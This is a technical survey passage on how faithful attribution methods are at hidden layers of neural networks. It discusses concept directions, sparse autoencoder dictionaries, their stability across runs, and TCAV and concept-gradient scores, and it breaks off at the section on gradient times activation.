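# Faithfulness of attribution methods for intermediate layers of neural networks

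## What it means to explain a network from a hidden layer

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each feature of the input a score for its part in producing that output. For a photograph, the features are usually pixels or patches, and the scores form a heatmap; for a text, the features are words. Attribution at a hidden layer instead scores quantities that the network computes on the way to its output. Some of these quantities track things a person would name, such as a wheel or a striped texture. Dozens of published methods produce such scores easily, but it is harder to determine whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the network.

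### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each sum with its nonlinear function is a neuron. The weights are fixed after training, so a layer's output depends only on the network's input. This output is called the layer's activation for that input. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

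Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filter at every position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In a language model, the activation is instead one long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called the logit. If the other logits stay fixed, a higher logit for "zebra" means a higher probability for that class. The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the logit changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the gradient takes little compute, which is a large part of why so many attribution methods use it. But the gradient describes the logit's behavior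 only near the current feature values.

### Cutting the network in two

Pick a hidden layer. Everything up to and including it is one function, h, which turns the input x into the activation a = h(x). Everything above it is a second function, g, which turns the activation into the output. So

f(x) = g(h(x)).

We call h the lower network and g the upper network. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call the pair a "slice" of the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, treat the lower part as a preprocessing step and apply each attribution method to the upper part. Most attribution methods do not require their features to be pixels, so they can be applied to g with a in place of x. A feature can then be a single neuron, a channel, a position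 in the grid, or a concept, meaning a direction in the space of activations that stands for something nameable. The method assigns each feature a number called its relevance score.

The reason to explain a network from a hidden layer is that pixels are poor terms for an explanation. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to explain in terms that a human understands. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) objects that a heatmap shows where the important features are but not what they are. For example, a bright patch on a zebra's flank is equally consistent with a network that responds to stripes and one that responds to the animal's outline.

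Leino and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a sports car. They found the units in a middle layer of VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, that most affected the output for "sports car", then traced the top two back to the pixels that drove them. Those pixels covered the car's wheel and side. When they switched the output to the difference between "sports car" and "convertible", the pixels driving the top unit were on the hard roof, roughly as one would hope.

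They also have evidence that hidden features carry over from one image to the next. They ranked the units of a late layer separately for each image and by an average over the whole class, then switched units off in order and recorded how fast the output fell. The class-wide ranking did almost as well as the image-by-image one for hidden units, but not for pixels, because the same pixel can be part of a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next. The test covered five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in one old network. The output also fell more steeply for hidden units than for pixels, but this is weaker evidence because removing one per cent of a layer's neurons is hardly comparable to removing one per cent of an image's pixels.

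Activation alone does not show what matters to the output, because the upper network may make little use of what is strongly active. Fel and colleagues point out that "grass" may be a good description of the activation that a photograph of a St Bernard produces, yet be of little use to the network in classifying the dog. Leino and colleagues compared choosing neurons by their effect on the output with choosing them by average activation. They kept only the chosen neurons of one layer, zeroed the rest, and measured how many images of a class the trimmed network still recognised. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14 per cent of the images, compared with 71 per cent when neurons were chosen by effect and 21 per cent when they were chosen by activation. They picked the number of neurons that gave the best result, which biases the comparison with the full network in favour of both trimmed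 versions. Choosing by effect still beat choosing by activation in all five classes they list, by margins ranging from 8 percentage points for "park bench" to 50 for "chainsaw".

Cutting the network at a hidden layer leaves the lower network unexplained. A score for a "wheel" channel describes what the upper network does with the channel, but not how the lower network produced its value or from which pixels. Rao and colleagues note that a method applied at the last spatial layer explains only a fraction of the model, which is much easier than explaining all of it. Grad-CAM, a popular method that turns the channels of a late convolutional layer into a heatmap, is normally used this way.

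An explanation can also be wrong because it mislabels a channel. A relevance score supports the claim that channel 37 raised the logit for "car", but not the claim that the channel detects wheels. If the channel also responds to clock faces, the explanation that a user reads will be wrong even if the score is correct.

### Sensitivity, contribution and removal effect

People use the word "relevance" for at least three different quantities.

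Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a feature. For feature i, it is the slope ∂g/∂ai at the current activation. Leino and colleagues define "influence" as this slope averaged over a set of inputs the user chooses.

The removal effect of a feature is the drop in output when that feature is removed and the others stay. A neuron always has some value, so removing a feature means setting it to a baseline, the value it takes when it counts as absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. If a′ is the baseline activation, the removal effect of feature i is g(a) minus the value of g after ai is set to a′i.

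A feature can have zero sensitivity but a large removal effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope, and therefore the sensitivity, is zero, but returning x to a baseline of 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. In this condition, called saturation, a small change in the feature does not affect the output, although the feature helped to produce it.

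Contribution is the share of the output that belongs to the feature. It is bookkeeping: g(a) − g(a′) is the amount to explain, and the method divides it among the features. The rule that nothing may go missing is completeness,

φ1 + φ2 + … + φn = g(a) − g(a′),

where φi is the score of feature i. Completeness gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits it with grounding the size and sign of an attribution, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends the theory to internal neurons, makes the related point that each score then reads as a portion of the change in output. A score of 1.5 means 1.5 logits.

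Leino and colleagues see no reason to require completeness of a measure of sensitivity. They add that even in game theory, where much of this mathematics comes from, one respectable index of a player's power satisfies it and another doesn't. Completeness is also a weak requirement, because it provides only one equation for n unknown scores. A method that gave the entire output to a feature picked at random would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues, who do want completeness, describe it as a sanity check, which seems about right.

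Both removal effect and contribution depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the product x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises by 1, and the standard methods give each feature one half because changing either feature alone has no effect. From a baseline of (1, 0), the output also rises by 1, but x2 gets all of it because only x2 has changed. The model is the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong.

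Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They pick a reference input, such as the black background for handwritten digits, and run it through the network, using each neuron's activation on that input as its baseline. A simpler practice at a hidden layer is to use zeros. On a ReLU layer, zero can naturally be read as the neuron not detecting its feature, but a pattern with some activations set to zero may be off-distribution, meaning that the lower network would not produce it for any real input. The upper network still computes an output for such a pattern, but it is not obvious how to interpret that output.

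### An example with three features

Three features are enough to pull these quantities apart. Take the upper network

g(a) = 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3)

at the activation a = (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature. One could imagine g as the logit for "car", a1 as a detector for road, and a2 and a3 as detectors for a wheel and a hubcap. Road adds 2. Either of the other two adds 3, and having both adds no more than having one, because min(1, a2 + a3) cannot exceed 1.

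A mask records which features keep their value (1) and which fall to the baseline (0). With three features there are eight masks:

| Mask (a1 a2 a3) | Features still on | g |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 100 | a1 | 2 |
| 010 | a2 | 3 |
| 001 | a3 | 3 |
| 110 | a1, a2 | 5 |
| 101 | a1, a3 | 5 |
| 011 | a2, a3 | 3 |
| 111 | all | 5 |

The slope of a1 is 2, removing it lowers the output by 2 whatever else is on, and its share of the output is 2.

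Removing a2 alone leaves the output at 5, and so does removing a3 alone, but removing both lowers it to 2. The slopes with respect to a2 and a3 are also zero, because a2 + a3 = 2 lies well inside the flat part of the function. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this type to argue that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss features whose effect has saturated.

The relevance of a2 depends on which quantity is meant. Its sensitivity is 0, and removing it from the full activation also has an effect of 0. Switching it on alone from the baseline adds 3 to the output. As contributions, a2 and a3 share a total of 3, and since they play identical roles, an even-handed method gives each 1.5. All these values are correct. They differ because a2 and a3 interact, meaning that no sum of separate effects reproduces their joint effect. For the scores of a2 and a3 to be right for every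 mask, each would have to be 0 and the two would have to add up to 3, which is impossible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They acknowledge that this leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. For relevance scores, it is more useful to define faithfulness narrowly, as agreement between what the scores imply about the model and what the model computes, for a stated set of changes to the activation.

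The three-feature example shows why the last clause is needed. A list of scores can be read as a prediction that removing a group of features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. The list (2, 0, 0) is exactly right for small changes and for the removal of any single feature, but it is off by 3 when a2 and a3 are removed together. The list (2, 1.5, 1.5) is right for that joint removal but off by 1.5 when only one of a2 and a3 is removed. Over all eight masks, (2, 0, 0) is wrong on two and (2, 1.5, 1.5) on four. The absolute errors sum to 6 for both lists, but the squared errors sum to 18 for (2, 0, 0) and 9 for (2, 1.5, 1.5). So even when the set of changes is fixed, which list counts as more faithful can depend on how the errors are measured.

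Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general version. They show that eight common attribution methods all fit a simple, usually linear, function to the model, and differ in the neighbourhood of changes over which they fit it and in the error they minimise. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the outputs for masked inputs. They prove that for any explanation that is accurate on one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest simple function. That distance is zero if the model is itself linear. Otherwise, an explanation can be called best only for a specified neighbourhood.

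The stated set can consist of real inputs instead of removals. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) use a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the upper network, to rebuild the model's output from the explanation alone. They then measure the gap between the rebuilt and original outputs over real inputs. This method deletes nothing, so it creates no off-distribution activations. It measures how the output varies across real inputs, not what would happen if a feature were removed.

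Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation is to people, and it is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. This matters for hidden layers, where "wheel" and "headlight" look like the right reasons for "car" even before anyone has tested them.

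They also propose measuring faithfulness by degree instead of judging it yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always reveal a mismatch between the two, and no method would meet a strict standard. How to measure the degree is still an open question. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

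The best-known proxy is the deletion test, which removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the highest-scoring features matter most, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve counts as better. Fel and colleagues apply the test to concepts by setting each concept's coefficient to zero in turn. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the standard objection to deleting pixels, which is that the output may fall merely because the damaged input is unlike anything in the network's training data.

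The test has another limitation on the three-feature example. Removing a1, then a2, then a3 takes the output from 5 to 3, 3 and 0. Removing a2 and a3 first, then a1, takes it from 5 to 5, 2 and 0. This order gets a worse mark because the output falls more slowly, although a2 and a3 together account for 3 of the 5 logits. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1.5, 1.5) get the same mark.

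## Choosing the layer and the features to score

In the three-feature example, the features road, wheel and hubcap were given. In a real network, someone has to choose a layer and decide what in it to score, and a bad choice can make the scores misleading with any attribution method.

### Neurons, channels and positions

The simplest features are the individual numbers in the layer's activation. For a photograph of the usual size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, produces 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or about 100,000 numbers. One can score each number separately, or give a single score to a whole channel or to a grid position, which covers everything the layer has computed about one patch of the image. Together these features make up the activation exactly, so no information is lost before scoring.

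Individual neurons are often hard to label. Fel and colleagues note that a neuron may contribute to several concepts at once, which researchers call superposition. Such a neuron's score mixes the effects of those concepts, and no single label fits the neuron.

The alternative is to score directions. A direction v is a list of weights, one per neuron. If the activation is a sum of directions,

a = u1·v1 + u2·v2 + … + uk·vk,

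then the coefficients u can take the place of the neurons as features. Removing concept 2 means setting u2 to zero. The directions can come from labelled examples or from the activations alone.

### Labelled concept directions

Kim and colleagues introduced the labelled kind in 2018 as concept activation vectors (CAVs). As Fel and colleagues describe the procedure, a person collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images as counterexamples, passes both sets through the lower network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score uses the slope of the output along that vector.

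The user has to know in advance which concepts to ask about. A worse problem is that the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be the labeled concept. Suppose a layer has one neuron for stripes and one for grass, and every striped example is a zebra standing on grass. The examples sit at (1, 1) and the random images at (0, 0), so the CAV points along (1, 1), weighting both neurons equally. If the upper network uses only the grass neuron, moving the activation along this "stripes" direction still raises the logit, and the user wrongly concludes that the network relies on stripes. A user who thinks of grass as a possible confounder can add counterexamples with grass but no stripes, at (0, 1), which turn the direction to (1, 0), at least for a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups.

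*Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that a CAV can also depend on where a concept appears in the image. If the network's activations vary with location and the stripes are always on the left of the example images, the CAV can represent stripes on the left. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, add that the concepts in an example set can be harder to learn than the classes the network predicts, in which case the explanation uses concepts the network may barely represent.

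A CAV also can't be reused at a different layer. Each layer has different neurons, and often a different number of them, so the user must train a new classifier for each one. Two "stripes" vectors trained on the same images may respond to different things. For example, one from an early layer could respond to any repeated edge, and one from a late layer to zebras. If "stripes" scores high at one layer and low at the next, the difference may therefore come from the vectors rather than the network.

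### Dictionaries learned from the activations

Unsupervised methods drop the labels and look for directions that recur. Collect the activations of n images, or pieces of images, as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for a dictionary V, whose k columns are the concept directions, and a matrix U, whose rows hold the coefficients, so that A ≈ UV^T. That is,

minimise ‖A − UV^T‖² over U and V,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Fel and colleagues showed that several well-known methods solve this same problem and differ in the constraints they put on U and V.

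ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) uses K-means clustering. Each row of U must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every image piece counts as an instance of exactly one concept, and the centre of its cluster replaces its activation. The centres lie close to real activations, which is good for the upper network, but a piece that shows both a wheel and a road must be assigned to only one of them. ACE gets its pieces by cutting images into segments, resizing them and filling in the surroundings with a baseline color. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues object that this fill can introduce artefacts.

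Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be orthonormal, V^T V = I. No linear dictionary of the same size has a lower squared reconstruction error. But PCA finds directions along which the activations vary. If every photograph of a dog contains a dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variation and PCA may miss it. Its reconstructions can also be off-distribution, because they can contain negative values that the layer's ReLU could not have produced.

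Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of U and V to be zero or positive. Concepts can then add to one another but not cancel, so the directions tend to represent parts of things. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) and CRAFT both use NMF. ICE factorises the grid of activations directly. Fel, Picard and colleagues object that this ties concepts to positions, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom become two concepts. This seems avoidable, because one direction can represent a concept anywhere in the image if A has one row per position, as in Akpudo and colleagues' setup.

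CRAFT avoids the issue by averaging over positions. It takes the images the model assigns to a class, correctly or not, cuts random crops from them, resizes the crops and factorises their averaged activations. Modern classifiers are trained on many crops, so crops should disrupt them less than segments with a filled-in background. For a new image x, CRAFT keeps the factor V fixed and finds the non-negative u that minimises ‖h(x) − uV^T‖².

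A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to copy activations. Its encoder computes coefficients u = ReLU(Wa + b) from an activation a, and its decoder rebuilds a as a sum of directions weighted by u. A penalty during training keeps most coefficients at zero, while the TopK variant instead keeps only the K largest. SAEs usually have many more directions than the layer has neurons, which suits superposition, and they train in batches on very large datasets.

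A concept can span several directions. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) groups activations that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, runs PCA within each group, and treats the leading directions together as one concept. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, keeps this method but changes how images are cut into pieces. Its version, HU-MCD, takes object outlines from a segmentation model and passes the mask through the network's layers along with the image, which removes the need for most of the filler around each piece. HU-MCD sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments per image, whereas earlier methods fixed it at a number such as 10 or 25.

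Akpudo and colleagues replace linear dictionaries with a variational autoencoder, whose decoder is nonlinear. They argue that a sum of directions cannot capture how activations relate to one another. Their experiments on a few image datasets cannot "prove", as they claim, that a valid decomposition should be nonlinear, though a nonlinear decoder may well rebuild the activations more closely. However, with such a decoder, changing a coefficient no longer moves the activation along a fixed direction, so any score describes the decoder and the upper network together.

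### How the dictionaries compare

Fel and colleagues ran PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, for ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The table gives averages over the classes.

| Network | Method | Relative reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
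| EfficientNetV2 | K-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| EfficientNetV2 | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.98 |
| ResNet-50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| MobileNetV2 | K-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

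Lower is better in every column except sparsity. Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but the numbers only make sense as the share that are zero, since K-means uses one concept per image and scores 0.95. They measured instability by extracting concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the most similar directions and measuring the distance within each pair. The last column gives the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activation.

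NMF reconstructs almost as well as PCA, within 0.03 on every network, and its concepts change much less when the images change. K-means concepts change the least, but its reconstruction score is a further 0.09 lower. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best compromise. That is reasonable on these numbers, though the numbers cover only three convolutional networks and no SAEs.

More strikingly, all the reconstructions are poor. Relative error usually means the length of what is missing divided by the length of the activation. If that is the definition here, NMF's error of 0.57 on ResNet-50 means it leaves out about a third of the activation's squared length, and on MobileNetV2 it leaves out more than half.

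### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction residual, r = a − uV^T, is the part of the activation a that a dictionary fails to rebuild. Concept methods usually compute their scores on g(uV^T), the output for the rebuilt activation, whereas the network computed g(a). Scores that are perfectly faithful to g(uV^T) can therefore be wrong about g(a).

In the three-feature network, g(a) = 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3), a dictionary can preserve the output but change a concept's removal effect. Suppose the dictionary has concepts for road (1, 0, 0) and hubcap (0, 0, 1), but none for wheel (0, 1, 0). It reconstructs the activation (1, 1, 1) as (1, 0, 1), with a relative error of 0.58. Both give an output of 5, so comparing outputs alone would not reveal the missing concept. Removing hubcap from the reconstruction lowers the output by 3, to 2, but removing it from the real activation leaves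 the output at 5 because wheel is still present.

A second dictionary, with concepts for wheel and hubcap but none for road, has the same relative error of 0.58. It rebuilds the activation as (0, 1, 1), and the output falls from 5 to 3. How much a residual matters therefore depends on what the upper network would have computed from the missing part, not just on the residual's size.

People who train SAEs on language models therefore measure the damage at the output too. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use a common measure called recovered cross-entropy,

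(H* − H0) / (Horig − H0),

where H is the model's error at predicting the next token: with the original activations (Horig), with the SAE's reconstructions (H*) and with the activations set to zero (H0). A value of 1 means that the reconstructions do no harm. But zeroing a whole layer can wreck a language model, so high values are easier to reach than they sound. If zeroing raised the error from 3 to 10, a recovery of 0.95 would still leave the error 0.35 higher than it was. And as the hubcap shows, even a perfect recovery wouldn't guarantee correct scores.

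One remedy is to score the residual too, which shows how much of the decision the concepts fail to explain. MCD adds a subspace, perpendicular to all the concepts, that holds whatever they miss. At the last hidden layer, where only a linear map to the logits remains, the scores of the concepts and this subspace add up exactly to the logit, apart from any constant term. Grobrügge and colleagues also split the classifier's weights for a class in the same way. The example in their overview diagram has a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of the weight lies outside every named concept.

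### Early layers and late layers

Choosing a late layer leaves little computation to explain. In ResNet-50, only one linear layer follows the penultimate layer, and several common scoring methods are exact when everything after the chosen layer is linear. Most of the network's nonlinear computation comes after an early layer, so scores there cover more of the model but are harder to get right. Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that gradients are noisy, and that gradient-based scores get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

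Fel and colleagues repeated their comparison on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50, again with ten classes and 16,000 images per class. They report that the last block tended to do better across the extraction metrics, and see this as support for the common practice of extracting concepts there.

The trend has another possible explanation. To make its classes separable by the end, a classifier pulls the activations of each class together. A layer that has discarded most of the differences between zebra photographs is easy to rebuild from a few directions, but it may also contain less to find. Fel, Picard and colleagues describe this drawback. Concepts that are separate in an earlier layer merge in later ones, and the resulting clusters can be impossible to interpret.

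CRAFT factorises a late layer first and goes back to earlier layers only where necessary. If a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that activate it most and factorises them again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In tests, people found the sub-concepts more coherent than the original concept. This is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a sub-concept still needs its own score at the earlier layer, and computing that score requires explaining all the layers in between.

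### Do two runs find the same dictionary?

Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, so the one a user gets may depend on chance. Each score can still correctly describe the effect of removing a particular direction. But if a second training run yields different directions, a claim such as "the network relies on concept 12" partly reflects the random seed.

How stable a method is also depends on what varies between runs. PCA gives the same result every time on the same data, but it was the least stable method in the 2023 comparison because the data changed between runs. NMF was fairly stable in that comparison, but Akpudo and colleagues note that its random starting point gives different matrices on every run.

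SAEs are not very stable across training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, a large vision model, changing only the random seed between runs. They paired up the directions from different runs and averaged the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE explained 89.5 per cent of the variance in the activations but scored only 0.54 for stability. A variant of NMF scored 0.93 but explained only 67 per cent. They say that, as a first approximation, a score near 0.5 means that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, but the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

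The proposed fix, the archetypal SAE, requires each concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. To keep this manageable, the method averages over 32,000 cluster centres instead of the whole dataset. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages and appears to achieve both good reconstruction and stability, explaining 89.3 per cent of the variance with a stability of 0.93. On DINOv2 activations for collages of four objects each, its concepts identified the objects with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the TopK SAE.

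*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes where the stability comes from. Archetypal SAEs start training from the cluster centres, and runs that start from the same centres tend to end up in similar places. The paper tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting point without the archetypal constraint. On a measure of disagreement between runs (lower is better), the ordinary SAE scored 0.433 on DINOv2 from a random start and 0.068 from the shared one. The full archetypal SAE scored 0.243. The ordering was the same on a small language model, Pythia-160m. The constraint thus seems to have made the runs agree less than they did with the shared start alone. The archetypal SAE also had the worst reconstruction in both models.

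This looks right to me as far as stability goes.

The pseudocode that Fel, Lubana and colleagues published sets the initial weights so that each direction starts at a cluster centre, in a fixed order. This shared start makes a dictionary reproducible, but so does fixing the random seed, and neither shows that the activations support that dictionary over the others. This criticism doesn't apply to the result on collages, which doesn't depend on agreement between runs.

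Brzozowski and Chung, who say the critique of archetypal SAEs is their own concurrent work, attribute the instability to a training objective that doesn't tie together the two vectors an SAE has for each feature. The encoder vector detects the feature, and the decoder vector writes it back. Across SAE designs, they found many features whose two vectors are aligned and a substantial group whose vectors are nearly perpendicular. Forcing the inner product of each pair to equal one made the dictionaries more consistent between seeds. It also nearly eliminated features that never activate, which were about 20 per cent of the features in a standard SAE with 4,096. They tested this on two small language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

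Stability figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each feature to its closest match, the share of features whose closest match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder vectors to agree on a one-to-one pairing. Only the stricter count prevents several features from being matched to the same one.

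Feature stability also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that after a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of features are stable at a sparsity setting of k = 64 and about 56 per cent at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. It also finds that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features will reappear, with an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.61 for how often a feature activates. A user could therefore flag doubtful features without training a second SAE.

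For attribution, the most important question is whether the unstable features drive the output, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that they mostly do not. Across models, layers and dictionary sizes, the stable features carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually and tended to respond to rare surface forms of the text. But the unstable features weren't just noise. In a synthetic model where the true features were known, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. Scoring such a subspace as a single feature, as MCD does, would avoid this seed-dependent division, although the subspace may be harder to name.

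## Scoring features with gradients and paths

Once a layer and a set of features are chosen, the quickest scores to compute are the partial derivatives ∂g/∂ai at the current activation. One backward pass from the logit gives them for every neuron. Most of the methods below start from these scores but differ in where they evaluate the derivatives and what they multiply them by.

A raw slope measures sensitivity in logits per unit of activation, so it depends on the neuron's scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide the upper network's weights on it by ten, every output stays the same, but the neuron's slope falls to a tenth of its original value. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) says that averaged slopes can work poorly in practice for this reason.

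### Slopes along a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, take the slope along a concept instead of a neuron. Let v be the concept activation vector for stripes, scaled to length one. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activation moves towards stripes. To get one number for the class, they compute S for every zebra photograph. The TCAV score is the share of those photographs for which S is positive.

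A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the logit in nine out of ten zebra photographs, but the score doesn't measure by how much. Suppose the upper network computes 0.01 times a stripes neuron plus 5 times a grass neuron. Both concepts get a score of 1, although the output is 500 times as sensitive to grass. A step towards a concept can also raise the logit in most photographs but lower it on average. If a concept has a slope of 0.1 in 60 photographs and −2 in the other 40, its score is 0.6 but its mean slope is −0.74. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of the slope and that one could use a measure that includes magnitude.

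Saturation is a problem for TCAV too. In the three-feature network, g(a) = 2·a1 + 3·min(1, a2 + a3), the logit for a photograph with a clear wheel and a clear hubcap has zero slope along either feature. TCAV therefore counts the photograph as not positive, just as it would if the wheel had lowered the logit.

Any two sets of images give a vector, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, a mean very close to 0.5 can pass the test, so a significant result doesn't show that the difference is large. At the last hidden layer, the rest of the network is linear, so the slope along a given vector is the same for every input and each vector's score can only be 0 or 1.

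TCAV also assumes that a concept is a straight direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, allow it to be any smooth function c(a) of the activation, which they get by fine-tuning a copy of the network to predict the concept. The shortest step that raises c points along its gradient ∇c. A small step of ε·∇c raises the concept by ε‖∇c‖² and the output by ε(∇c · ∇g). Dividing the second by the first gives the concept gradient,

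CG = (∇c · ∇g) / ‖∇c‖²,

in logits per unit of concept. Many other steps would raise the concept equally. One could make an image redder and leave everything else alone, or make it redder and change a shape as well. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest step, which seems natural, but it is a choice and the score depends on it.

If the concept is linear, CG has the same sign as the CAV sensitivity S, so counting signs gives the same TCAV score, but the sizes can differ. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the output is 0.1·c0 + c1, so c1 matters ten times as much as c0. The hidden layer they score stores c0 at a hundredth of its size. The CAV formula gives sensitivities of 10 for c0 and 1 for c1, whereas CG gives the correct 0.1 and 1. They add that such extreme scaling rarely seems to occur in trained networks, and the choice of normalisation made almost no difference on their bird classifier.

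They also trained a small network on the sum 0.36·c0 + 0.23·c1, with each concept a sine function of one input, so the correct slopes were known. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs at three layers. Some of that gap may come from a difference in units, since a CAV of length one gives a slope per unit of activation, while the correct slopes are per unit of concept.

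The larger test used photographs of birds labelled with 112 attributes, such as bill shape. Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by score for each photograph and measured the share of the bird's actual attributes that ranked in the top 30. On ResNet-50, the share was 98 per cent for CG and 61 per cent for TCAV. On two other networks, it was 98 per cent for CG and 72 or 73 per cent for TCAV. However, the test measures agreement with the labels, and a classifier can ignore an attribute that the bird has. If it ignores a striped breast, for example, a faithful method should give stripes a low score, which would lower the method's result on this test.

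Bai and colleagues' advice on overlapping concepts has a similar problem. They recommend scoring concepts separately because the results match human labels far better than joint scores do (98 per cent against 31 in the top-30 test). That is a good reason if the user wants to know what happens when everything correlated with a concept moves with it. Joint scores are just as accurate, but they measure the effect of changing one concept while holding the others fixed. Take y = x0 + x1, with concepts c0 = x0 and c1 = x0 + 0.1·x1. The concepts get 1 and about 1.09 when scored separately, but −9 and 10 when scored jointly. The joint scores are correct, though they look absurd, because raising c0 while holding c1 fixed requires lowering x1 by ten times as much.

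### Gradient times activation

To get from a slope to a contribution, multiply it by the distance between the feature and its baseline. With a baseline of zero, this gives gradient times activation,

φi = ai · ∂g/∂ai.

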